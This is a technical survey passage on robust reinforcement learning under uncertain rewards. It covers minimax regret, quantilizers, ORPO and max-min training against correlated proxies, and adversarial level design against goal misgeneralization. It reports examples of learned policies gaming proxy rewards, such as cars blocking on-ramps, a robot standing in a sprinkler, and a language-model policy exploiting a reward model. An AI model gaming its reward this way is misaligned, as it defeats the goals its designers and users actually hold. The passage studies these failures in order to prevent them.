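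Maximin is much easier when only the rewards are uncertain, because a policy's return is linear in the reward (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). For a fixed policy, the adversary only has to minimise a linear function over R. If R is a finite list of reward functions or a set defined by linear constraints, the maximin problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

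Regret adds the return of the best policy for each reward function. This best return is the maximum of many linear functions, so it is convex, and the adversary has to maximize a convex function over R. The maximum is always at a corner of R, but there may be a vast number of corners. If each of 50 rewards has its own upper and lower bound, R has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion. With a short list of candidate reward functions, an algorithm can check each one, and minimax regret also becomes a linear program.

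The number of unknown rewards matters more than the size of the environment. Regan and Boutilier (2010) observe in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* that the adversary's rival policy must be the best policy for at least one of the possible reward functions. If there are few such policies, a program can go through them one by one. In random problems with 64 states, they found an average of about 2 such policies when the reward had two dimensions, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. Listing the policies for eight dimensions took a little over 22 hours on average.

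An incomplete list of policies is often good enough. In problems with 256 states and six reward dimensions, a list of 500 policies brought the error in the minimax regret below 2%. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, then updated the list while waiting for the user's next answer, dropping policies that earlier answers had ruled out and adding new ones. They tested this on a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The system has to weigh finishing the task against delay and intrusive prompts, and its reward function has 12 unknown numbers. The program needed about 12 questions to cut its bound on regret to a fifth of the starting level and about 60 to find the optimal policy. With a fixed list of the same kind, the bound stalled at 18% and the program never found the optimal policy.

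Under a maximin objective, an agent can do better if it observes its rewards. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which one gives a reward of 1 every time and which gives nothing. If it cannot observe the rewards, its best policy is to toss a coin at every step, which gives a worst-case return of 5 when γ = 0.9. If it can, the first reward shows it which action to choose from then on, and its worst-case return rises to 9.5.

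But if the adversary may also choose any blend of the two reward functions, it can make both actions give a reward of half a point. The agent then learns nothing from the rewards, and the return falls back to 5. How much an agent can gain by learning about its reward function while acting therefore depends on which reward functions the uncertainty set contains.

The advantage of maximin also disappears when the adversary controls both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. Grand-Clément proves, with a construction that ChatGPT found, that even calculating the worst-case return of a given policy can then be NP-hard. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state and are tied to the probability of reaching it. When rewards depend only on the current state and action, standard methods can still work under additional assumptions about the uncertainty set.

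### Keeping several policies instead of one

A single policy has to compromise between all the goals the designer might have. If the designer can determine which goal applies just before the agent starts work, it may be better to prepare a few policies in advance and pick one then. The courier firm could keep A for customers who care about speed and C for those who care about their vases. For any weight a customer puts on speed, the better of the two scores at most 0.1 points below the best policy, whereas B alone has a worst-case regret of 2.

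Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study this for any number k of prepared policies. They want to keep k small because, for example, a hospital may have to validate each treatment protocol and a rescue team has to train for each plan. Their candidate environments can differ in rewards, in how they respond to actions, or both.

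The problem is NP-hard even for k = 1 if the policy cannot randomise or remember the past. The proof turns a logical formula into a set of environments, each of which checks one clause. The policy's actions set the variables to true or false, so a policy without regret exists only if some setting of the variables satisfies every clause.

The algorithm searches through the ways of grouping the environments and finds the best shared policy for each group, skipping any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. On 13 single-policy test problems with a five-minute limit, it proved its answer optimal in nine, while the best earlier exact method did so in three. Regret always fell most when a second policy was added. In a small version of Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent must cross ice without knowing where the holes are, the worst-case regret was 1.00 with one policy and zero with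 two.

In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when the rewards are known but the environment's behaviour is not. In a simulated data centre with uncertain cooling, the estimated worst-case regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. They also show that checking whether a given portfolio meets a regret target is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real numbers in a range. Their experiments therefore estimate regret from random samples, which can miss the worst case.

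In this setting the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has to try the policies and compare their returns. With ten policies, only about half of the test runs had identified the best one after 10,000 trials, although the policy they recommended was nearly as good. This method depends on a reward signal that reflects the true goal.

An agent can also leave some choices to people while it works. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, propose offering the user a menu of actions in each state. Whatever the user picks from the menus over time, the total loss has to stay below a limit under every plausible model. Checking this is hard too, because finding a model under which the loss exceeds the limit is NP-hard even when every menu has only one item.

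The method was applied to blood pressure treatment, using uncertain forecasts of each patient's blood pressure and cholesterol. The limit was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about eleven days in full health. The method could guarantee a real choice within that limit for 93.6% of the 32 million adults with more than one admissible treatment. When it ignored the uncertainty, its menus met the limit for only 0.2%.

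## Does training against the worst plausible reward prevent reward hacking?

Syed and Schapire's learner needs a list of the features that matter, and Regan and Boutilier's program needs limits on every unknown reward. A designer may have neither, but will often have a single proxy reward and a record of acceptable behaviour, from people or from an earlier system. Reward hacking begins when a learner optimises the proxy so hard that its behaviour departs from that record. Several methods therefore use the record to limit how wrong the proxy can be, and optimise for the worst case within that limit.

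### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the simplest of these methods while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, uses the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by their expected score on the proxy goal, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions the person might take.

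Suppose the courier firm's drivers have 1,000 equally common ways of handling a delivery, and the firm ranks them by speed. The fastest is to drive the wrong way down a one-way street, which does 1,000 points of hidden harm. The others do none, so the average harm is one point per delivery. A driver who maximises speed uses the one-way street every time and does 1,000 points of harm per delivery. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the fastest 100 ways, so it uses the street in one of every 100 deliveries on average, and its average harm is 10 points per delivery.

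A tenfold increase is the most that can happen when q = 0.1. Keeping the top fraction q and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one means dividing them by q. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) of taking an action a is therefore at most γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be a cost that the proxy misses. The designer doesn't know it, but it is never negative and averages at most C under γ. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{C}{q}.$$

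No other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher on the proxy than a quantilizer. Suppose a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. An adversary can then put the entire hidden cost on that action, so that the cost still averages C under γ but more than C/q under the strategy. To stay within C/q however the cost is distributed, a strategy must therefore cap each action's probability at 1/q times its probability under γ. A quantilizer scores highest under that cap because it raises the top-ranked actions to the cap, one after another, until the probabilities add up to one.

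The guarantee also requires the hidden part of the reward to be a cost. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers the case where it can also be a benefit. If no action has a hidden benefit above b, the quantilizer may lose a further (1 − q)b/q. With q = 0.1 and b = 1, that is 9 points on top of the 10. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee. A huge hidden benefit in slow deliveries can then cancel a huge hidden cost in fast ones, so the drivers' average looks fine, but the quantilizer makes only the fast deliveries and incurs their hidden cost.

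Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, with recordings of human play as the base distribution. A car had to reach a finishing line but earned its reward for being far to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned its reward for leaning forwards. In a pinball game, the player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy reward in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than it on the true goal each time. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball, although pinball is the only task to which the guarantee applies.

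A quantilizer is only as good as its base distribution, γ, and according to MIRI, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they face the same kind of decision repeatedly. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions separately, with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of ten actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under γ. To keep the factor at ten, the agent has to quantilize once over complete policies.

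### When is a proxy good enough?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a flawed proxy by its correlation with the true reward. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars that optimised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them never got onto it.

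To define the correlation, we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, here a model of ordinary human driving. Call the rescaled proxy P and the rescaled true reward T. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[P\,T]=r,\qquad r>0,$$

where the average runs over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. With r = 1 the proxy is perfect on familiar behaviour. Elsewhere, P and T may differ by any amount. Laidlaw and colleagues then define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true return than the reference policy. This is a low bar, since a policy that exploits the proxy but still edges past the reference policy does not count.

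Their remedy is Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. A policy's *occupancy measure* μ gives the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that it spends taking each action in each situation. ORPO maximises

$$m-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D},\qquad D=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\right]-1,$$

where m is the average of P under the new policy π. D is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two occupancy measures. If the things the new policy does are on average six times as common as they were under the reference policy, D is 5. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, D is 9. The better the correlation, the smaller the penalty for moving away.

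Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It differs in two ways. First, it compares the two policies' actions in each situation but does not account for how often each situation arises. Second, it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step stayed close to it when only their actions were compared, but the small differences added up and the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. The first difference disappears for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because its answer does not lead to later situations.

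The table gives the true reward in five environments, as the median of five runs, with higher numbers better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | ORPO | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
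| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In the pandemic simulation, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In the glucose simulation, the proxy is the cost of treatment and the true reward is the patient's health. The proxy gives the tomato-watering robot a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. For the language model, the proxy is a small reward model and the true reward is a larger one.

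In every environment, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy and ORPO did better. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a designer with an underspecified objective can't do.

### The worst reward that still correlates

ORPO trains on one proxy and adds a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead set up a game. The adversary may choose any true reward that correlates with the proxy at level r on the reference policy's behaviour, and the learner follows the maximin rule. They solve the adversary's half of the game with Lagrange multipliers. The geometry behind their proof gives the same answer in fewer steps:

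1. Let L = μ_π/μ_ref be the ratio between the new policy's occupancy and the reference policy's. The new policy's average true reward is then the reference policy's average of L·T. Because T averages zero under the reference policy, this equals the average of (L − 1)·T.
2. Split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part that doesn't: T = rP + √(1 − r²)·N. Here N has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The adversary can choose N and nothing else.
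3. The part that follows the proxy contributes r·m to the new policy's return.
4. Split the change in behaviour in the same way: L − 1 = mP + W, where W is uncorrelated with P. The average square of L − 1 is D, so the average square of W is D − m².
5. The adversary wants the average of W·N to be as low as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it cannot be lower than −√(D − m²), and it reaches that value when N points in exactly the opposite direction to W.

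The worst-case improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is therefore

$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-m^2}.$$

To reach a mean proxy reward of m, a policy must diverge from the reference policy by at least m² (step 4). The formula penalises only the divergence beyond this minimum.

Suppose r = 0.6, so that √(1 − r²) = 0.8. A policy with a mean proxy reward of 2 and a divergence of 5 has a guaranteed improvement of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × √(5 − 4) = +0.4. A more aggressive policy doubles the mean proxy reward to 4, but its divergence is 32. Its guarantee is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × √(32 − 16) = −0.8, so it could be worse than keeping the existing policy.

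Laidlaw and colleagues had proved a weaker lower bound, equal to ORPO's objective divided by r, which gives about +0.35 and −0.88 for these two policies. The new bound is exact, since some reward in the set attains it. But both bounds are positive exactly when m is greater than √((1 − r²)D), so max-min can't certify an improvement that the older bound would have missed, though it does change which policy the learner prefers.

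The condition is hard to meet. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. A quantilizer that samples from this tenth has D = 9, so it is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy only if r is above 0.81. With r = 0.6, it could do worse than the reference policy.

### Training against a formula

A formula gives the adversary's best reply, so Liu and colleagues don't need to train a second player. Their program repeatedly runs the current policy, rescales the proxy rewards, estimates m and D, and adjusts the policy to raise the guaranteed improvement.

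D is hard to estimate when there are very many possible situations. Both teams train a classifier network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and calculate the ratio L from its output. In ORPO's published code, the classifier gets so few updates that it learns almost nothing. In the traffic simulation, its loss stayed near 1.4, the loss of a network that rates every case as fifty-fifty. With more updates, the loss fell below 0.2. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested ORPO with a better-trained classifier.

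The next table gives the true rewards in their experiments. The reference policies' scores differ from those in the earlier table, so scores are comparable only within each table.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better classifier | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
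| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

Max-min beat the reference policy in all five environments. Standard ORPO beat it in four but fell below it in the pandemic simulation, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. But ORPO had a higher true reward than max-min in traffic, tomato watering and the language model. The choice between the two methods is close for a designer who cares about the single true reward used in each test.

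For the language model, Liu and colleagues also tried averaging an ensemble of five reward models, all started from the same 70-million-parameter network and differing only in their random seeds. The resulting policy had the highest proxy score in the comparison, −0.17 against −0.21 for max-min, but a true reward of only 16.12. Max-min training can still use a better reward model as its proxy.

The language-model test uses a small policy, with 1.4 billion parameters, and its "true" reward comes from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, not from people. In their own version of this test, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack even the large reward model with enough training.

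Max-min optimises the worst-case return and does much better on it than ORPO. In the traffic simulation, the worst-case return was −268 standard deviations for max-min and about −51,000 for ORPO with a penalty matched to the same r. The figures were −63 and about −292,000 in the pandemic simulation, and −1.7 and −255 in the glucose simulation. These gaps probably overstate max-min's advantage, because matching the penalty to r confined ORPO to a narrow range of penalty strengths. Liu and colleagues note that ORPO would normally be tuned over a wider range.

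All of these worst-case returns are also below zero. The reference policy's worst-case return is exactly zero, because m and D are both zero when the policy doesn't change. A learner that solved the game perfectly would get at least zero, since it could copy the reference policy. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, the learner started as a copy of the reference policy, and training moved it to a policy with a lower worst-case return. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that these policies improved on the reference policy, and the evidence that they did is their score on one true reward per environment.

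Liu and colleagues also ran a broader test, with similar results. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, they drew 1,000 random weightings of the true reward's features at each of several levels of correlation, and scored every policy under all of them. Max-min had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. Random weightings are much milder than an adversary, but they may be closer to the mistakes designers make.

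### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The adversary's reward can be absurd. In step 5, that reward penalises any change in behaviour that the proxy does not explain. If the courier firm's drivers start using a different car park, the adversary can attach a large penalty to that car park, although no customer cares where the van is parked. A learner that guards against such rewards may give up real improvements without any benefit.

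In the pandemic simulation, ORPO improved on the reference policy by only 1.1 points, compared with 9.6 for training on the true reward. In the glucose simulation, it improved by 25,000 points, compared with 29,200. Caution can't account for the whole shortfall in the pandemic simulation, because the proxy contains no information about political cost, so even a less cautious method could not have optimised for it.

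Liu and colleagues respond to this objection with *linear max-min*, a variant in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights, as in Syed and Schapire's game. The adversary can change the weights within the limits of the correlation, but it can't penalise a car park unless car parks are one of the features. This variant had a higher true reward than general max-min in both environments tested, with −675 against −750 in traffic and −9.90 against −11.01 in the pandemic simulation. The weights also help a designer diagnose problems with the proxy. Under every method, the pandemic adversary put the most weight on a feature for the level of lockdown, so the designer should check that feature first.

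However, the true reward includes journey time in the traffic environment and political cost in the pandemic environment, and neither was on the learner's list. The true reward was therefore outside the adversary's set, so the guarantee did not apply to it. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary reweight the true reward's features instead, the linear variant lost much of its advantage, while general max-min hardly changed.

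The linear variant was not tried in the other three environments. The glucose and language-model rewards each have a single feature, which leaves nothing to reweight, and the tomato reward doesn't break down neatly into features. The glucose simulator offers many health measures, but choosing features from them takes medical knowledge.

### Choosing r

Max-min training requires someone to choose r, which sets how far to trust the proxy. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and no single value beat the reference policy in all four environments. In tomato watering, values from 0.2 to 0.6 beat it. In traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 did, and in the pandemic and glucose simulations, only values of 0.7 and above did.

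They suggest starting with a moderate r, because values of 0.3 to 0.4 were the most robust in traffic and tomato watering. This advice would have failed in the other two simulations. At r = 0.3, the true reward was −19.27 in the pandemic simulation and −118,300 in the glucose simulation, both far below the reference policy's. For their main experiments, they chose r by the policy's worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. The policies trained with the chosen values beat the reference policy every time. But a higher r usually means a weaker adversary and so a higher worst-case return, which biases this method towards trusting the proxy.

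They attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution. At r = 0.1, the traffic policy scored −1,428, compared with −1,004 for the reference policy. But a perfectly cautious learner would have stayed with the reference policy instead of scoring below it. In theory, underestimating r only makes the guarantee smaller, which does no harm if the policy raises the proxy reward. It seems more likely that training failed to solve the game, which would also explain the negative worst-case returns.

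A designer who can judge the true reward in individual cases can estimate r. The firm could have someone score a random sample of ordinary deliveries, then calculate the correlation between these scores and the proxy. With 100 independent deliveries and a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end for a more pessimistic policy. This lowers the guarantee of the first policy in the worked example from +0.4 at r = 0.6 to about +0.03.

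### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

A sample of ordinary deliveries, however large, gives no information about actions that drivers never take. The correlation doesn't limit the true reward for these actions, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily bad, and D is infinite. Quantilizers avoid the problem by never taking such actions. ORPO and max-min have to detect them, and the classifier can miss them. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the classifier found no unfamiliar behaviour, which Liu and colleagues think may reflect its limits.

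The worst-case returns exclude unfamiliar behaviour, and its frequency is reported separately. Excluding it can change which method ranks higher. In tomato watering, ORPO with the better classifier had a better worst-case return on familiar behaviour than max-min (−1.09 versus −1.37). But about 3 in 100,000 of its steps were unfamiliar, compared with about 1 in 100,000 for max-min. Max-min is the safer of the two only if the worst unfamiliar step is more than about 13,500 standard deviations below average. A spoiled tomato is not that bad, but a single step in another setting might be.

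The same rule also excludes useful actions. If no recorded driver has ever left a parcel with a neighbour, a learner that strictly follows the theory will never try it, even when nobody answers and it is raining. The designer can add such actions to the reference policy, for instance by making it sometimes act at random, as both teams did in the tomato environment. In the real world, however, those random actions can do harm.

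## Can an adversary that chooses the training situations teach the intended goal?

In the mouse example, the reward function is correct, so the adversary doesn't need to change it. The mouse learns the wrong goal because almost every training maze has the cheese in the corner. A designer who can generate mazes can let an adversary choose them instead of sampling them at random. Researchers call this *unsupervised environment design*. The designer must then decide what to reward the adversary for.

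Rewarding the adversary for the learner's low scores works badly. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* describes a test in which the adversary twisted the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Over the first 300 rounds, the researchers raised the limit on the twisting force from a tenth of the robot's strength to all of it. After they stopped constraining the adversary, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. In mazes, an adversary with the same objective walls off the goal.

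### Rewarding the adversary for regret

The method that the paper proposes, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks. The *protagonist* is the learner that the designer wants to use. The *antagonist* is a second learner that attempts the same mazes, and the *adversary* builds them. Each training round has four steps:

1. The adversary places the starting point, then the goal, then one obstacle after another.
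2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. All three networks learn from the result. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If the antagonist's best score is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the adversary's reward is 0.7. The reward is zero in a maze that neither learner can solve, and almost zero in one that both solve quickly.

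The adversary scores highest with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Suppose quick solutions score higher than slow ones, and the antagonist can get 0.95 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one. If the protagonist fails both, the adversary scores higher with the short maze. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's skill.

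A theorem for PAIRED shows that the protagonist's policy minimises the largest regret if the protagonist cannot gain by changing its strategy, and the adversary and the antagonist cannot gain even by changing theirs together. Goal misgeneralization can persist when only such a joint change would help. For example, the cheese may always be in the corner, with both learners always running there. If the adversary moves the cheese, both learners miss it and the estimated regret is still zero. If the antagonist learns to look for cheese while it is still in the corner, it scores no more than before. Neither change helps without the other, so the three networks can settle into a stable state in which the protagonist has the wrong goal. Random exploration may get them out of this state if the antagonist happens upon the cheese after the adversary moves it.

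A second theorem gives two conditions under which minimax regret produces a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. At least one such policy must exist, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of scores within either group. With γ = 0.99 and one point for the cheese, the second condition holds if attempts end after 68 steps, because the slowest success is still worth just over half a point. With much longer attempts, a very slow success is worth so little that minimax regret may accept a failure instead.

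The researchers tested the trained agents on unfamiliar mazes designed by people. In a labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In another maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each method had only 50 trials per maze, from five training runs. These tests also measured navigation skill, since the goal was always a visible green square and there was no competing proxy.

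### Allowing only feasible situations

An adversary can also keep minimising the learner's return if something stops it from choosing impossible levels. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call a level *feasible* if some policy can earn at least a benchmark return λ in it. In their method, FARR, the adversary chooses levels to minimise

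$$U^{\lambda}(\pi;\theta)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)<\lambda\\ V(\pi;\theta) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where C is a large number. An infeasible level therefore costs the adversary more than it could gain from the learner's failure.

In one of their examples, a robot has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which one holds it. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder and the right one is locked. The robot loses points if it tries and fails. An unrestricted adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try. With λ = 1 and C = 500, the adversary puts the bowl in the middle cabinet, and the robot learns to fetch it every time.

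In a larger test, a learner stands on a small platform surrounded by lava and looks for an invisible goal. It loses a point per step for up to 20 steps. If it steps into the lava, it loses 15 points and the attempt ends, even if the goal is there. A return-minimising adversary always puts the goal in the lava. The learner then does best by stepping into the lava immediately, since it would lose 20 points by searching for all 20 steps. Random goals led to the same behaviour because most of them were in the lava.

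With λ = −10, FARR penalised the adversary for goals in the lava, and its learner had the best worst-case score over the goals on the platform. A regret-based adversary also mostly chose platform goals, but it didn't concentrate on the hardest ones, so its learner's worst-case score was lower. FARR also did well with three simulated walking and running robots at every benchmark the researchers tried, while regret and random sampling did well only at some.

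A mouse can score well on the benchmark and still have a distorted goal. Suppose λ is 0.5 and even the best mouse earns only 0.5 in the hardest feasible maze, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.5 overall. In another maze, the cheese is five steps away and a direct route earns 0.95. A mouse that visits the corner first and needs 60 steps still earns 0.55, which is enough under FARR. Its regret is 0.40, so the detour would be a serious fault under minimax regret. A mouse that ran to the corner and stayed there would still fail under FARR, because it would earn nothing in a feasible maze.

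FARR also needs a way to tell which levels are feasible. Lanier and colleagues trained a separate agent on each level the adversary proposed, and found new levels by random search. This is practical when the adversary controls a few numbers, such as the strength of a push, but takes a lot of compute when the adversary designs whole mazes.

### Why ordinary training can accept the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply minimax regret directly to goal misgeneralization. They call a level *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. The share of these levels rises from α in training to β after release, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

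They assume that training may stop at any policy within ε of the best. Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, this training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level. After release, that policy earns over βC less than the best policy would.

The proof constructs such a policy one level at a time. In each distinguishing level, the policy copies a proxy-seeker that loses more than C. In every other level, it copies any proxy-seeker, since none of them loses anything there. In training, the policy loses at most one point in a share α of the levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. After release, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

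Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing and ε is 0.01. A mouse that always heads for the corner and stays there loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training may accept it. An adversary can instead present only mazes in which the cheese is within reach but off the mouse's route. Ignoring discounting, the mouse earns 0 in each when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 1, compared with an average loss of at most 0.01 in ordinary training.

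The theorem shows that ordinary training can accept the corner-seeking mouse, but not how often it will. The cheese-seeking mouse passes the same test with a slightly better score. The network's structure and earlier training help determine which of the two goals it learns.

### What minimax regret guarantees

The second theorem says that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum also earns within ε of the best possible true return after release. The argument is short:

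1. A mouse that can see the whole maze can, in principle, act perfectly in every maze. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of this optimum has a regret of at most ε under any mix of levels the adversary can choose.
3. The mix of levels after release, $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$, is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen.

In symbols,

$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\;\le\;\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

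The proof never refers to the proxy goal, so the designer doesn't have to guess which wrong goal the learner might acquire. But the adversary must be able to produce levels that expose the wrong goal, and the reward must be correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every mix of levels must be within ε of the minimax-regret optimum. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within δ of the maximum, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ.

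Comparing the two theorems at the same ε is somewhat unfair to ordinary training, because coming within 0.01 of the best return in every maze is much harder than doing so on average. Ordinary training can also give a guarantee if it is precise enough, since an average loss of at most ε means an average loss of at most ε/α in the distinguishing mazes. With α = 0.01, keeping that loss to 0.01 would require coming within 0.0001 of the best average return. With one distinguishing maze in 100,000, it would require coming within a ten-millionth. The adversary's practical advantage is that it makes the rare mazes common, so the learner gets a strong signal from them long before training is that precise.

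The guarantee also weakens if the learner cannot see the whole level. Suppose some mazes hide the cheese in one of two closed boxes. The mouse earns 1 if it opens the right box first and 0.4 if it opens the wrong one first. It can do no better than toss a coin, which gives it an average regret of 0.3 wherever the cheese is. Since no policy can bring the worst case below 0.3, a policy with regret of up to 0.3 in ordinary mazes is still optimal under minimax regret. For example, the mouse could run to the empty corner in 30% of them.

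### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three small worlds, all 13-by-13 grids in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The last column gives roughly what share of the training levels had to be distinguishing levels for the agent to learn the intended goal when an ordinary method drew levels at random.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
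|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the third world, each chest takes one key to open. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but with ten keys and only three chests, a mouse that collects them all wastes time it should have spent opening chests.

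The researchers mixed distinguishing levels into training at rates from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also ran training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They then scored each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

The ordinary method, *domain randomization*, draws every training level at random from the mix. The researchers compared it with two adversaries that are not neural networks. Each is designed to fill a store of 4,096 levels with ones where the learner's regret is high.

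In about two thirds of its rounds, *robust prioritized level replay* draws new levels from the same mix, runs the current policy in them and estimates the regret, but doesn't train on them. In the other rounds, it trains the learner on stored levels, favouring those with the highest regret, and updates their regret estimates. Levels with low regret drop out of the store.

*ACCEL* (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) adds a third activity. It copies levels it has just used for training and makes 12 small random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Copies with high estimated regret go into the store. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. But once the store held a single maze with the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could fill the store with variants of that maze.

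The researchers tried two ways of estimating the regret that both adversaries need. The *max-latest* estimate takes the highest score the learner has ever reached in the level and subtracts the current policy's average score. The *oracle-latest* estimate subtracts the same average from the highest score possible in the level. In the cheese worlds, a program calculated that score from the shortest path. In the levels with keys and chests, it checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting them. Oracle-latest shows what the adversaries could do with a perfect estimate, which designers rarely have.

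In the cheese-in-the-corner world, every regret-based method taught the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10%. Some of these regret-based methods also worked at lower rates. ACCEL with the oracle-latest estimate did well in all three worlds even when one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Level replay with the max-latest estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

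The agents that failed were still competent. They earned high returns in ordinary levels, and they reached the corner or the dish in the cheese mazes that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the keys-and-chests world, the evidence of their competence is that they carried more keys than they could use.

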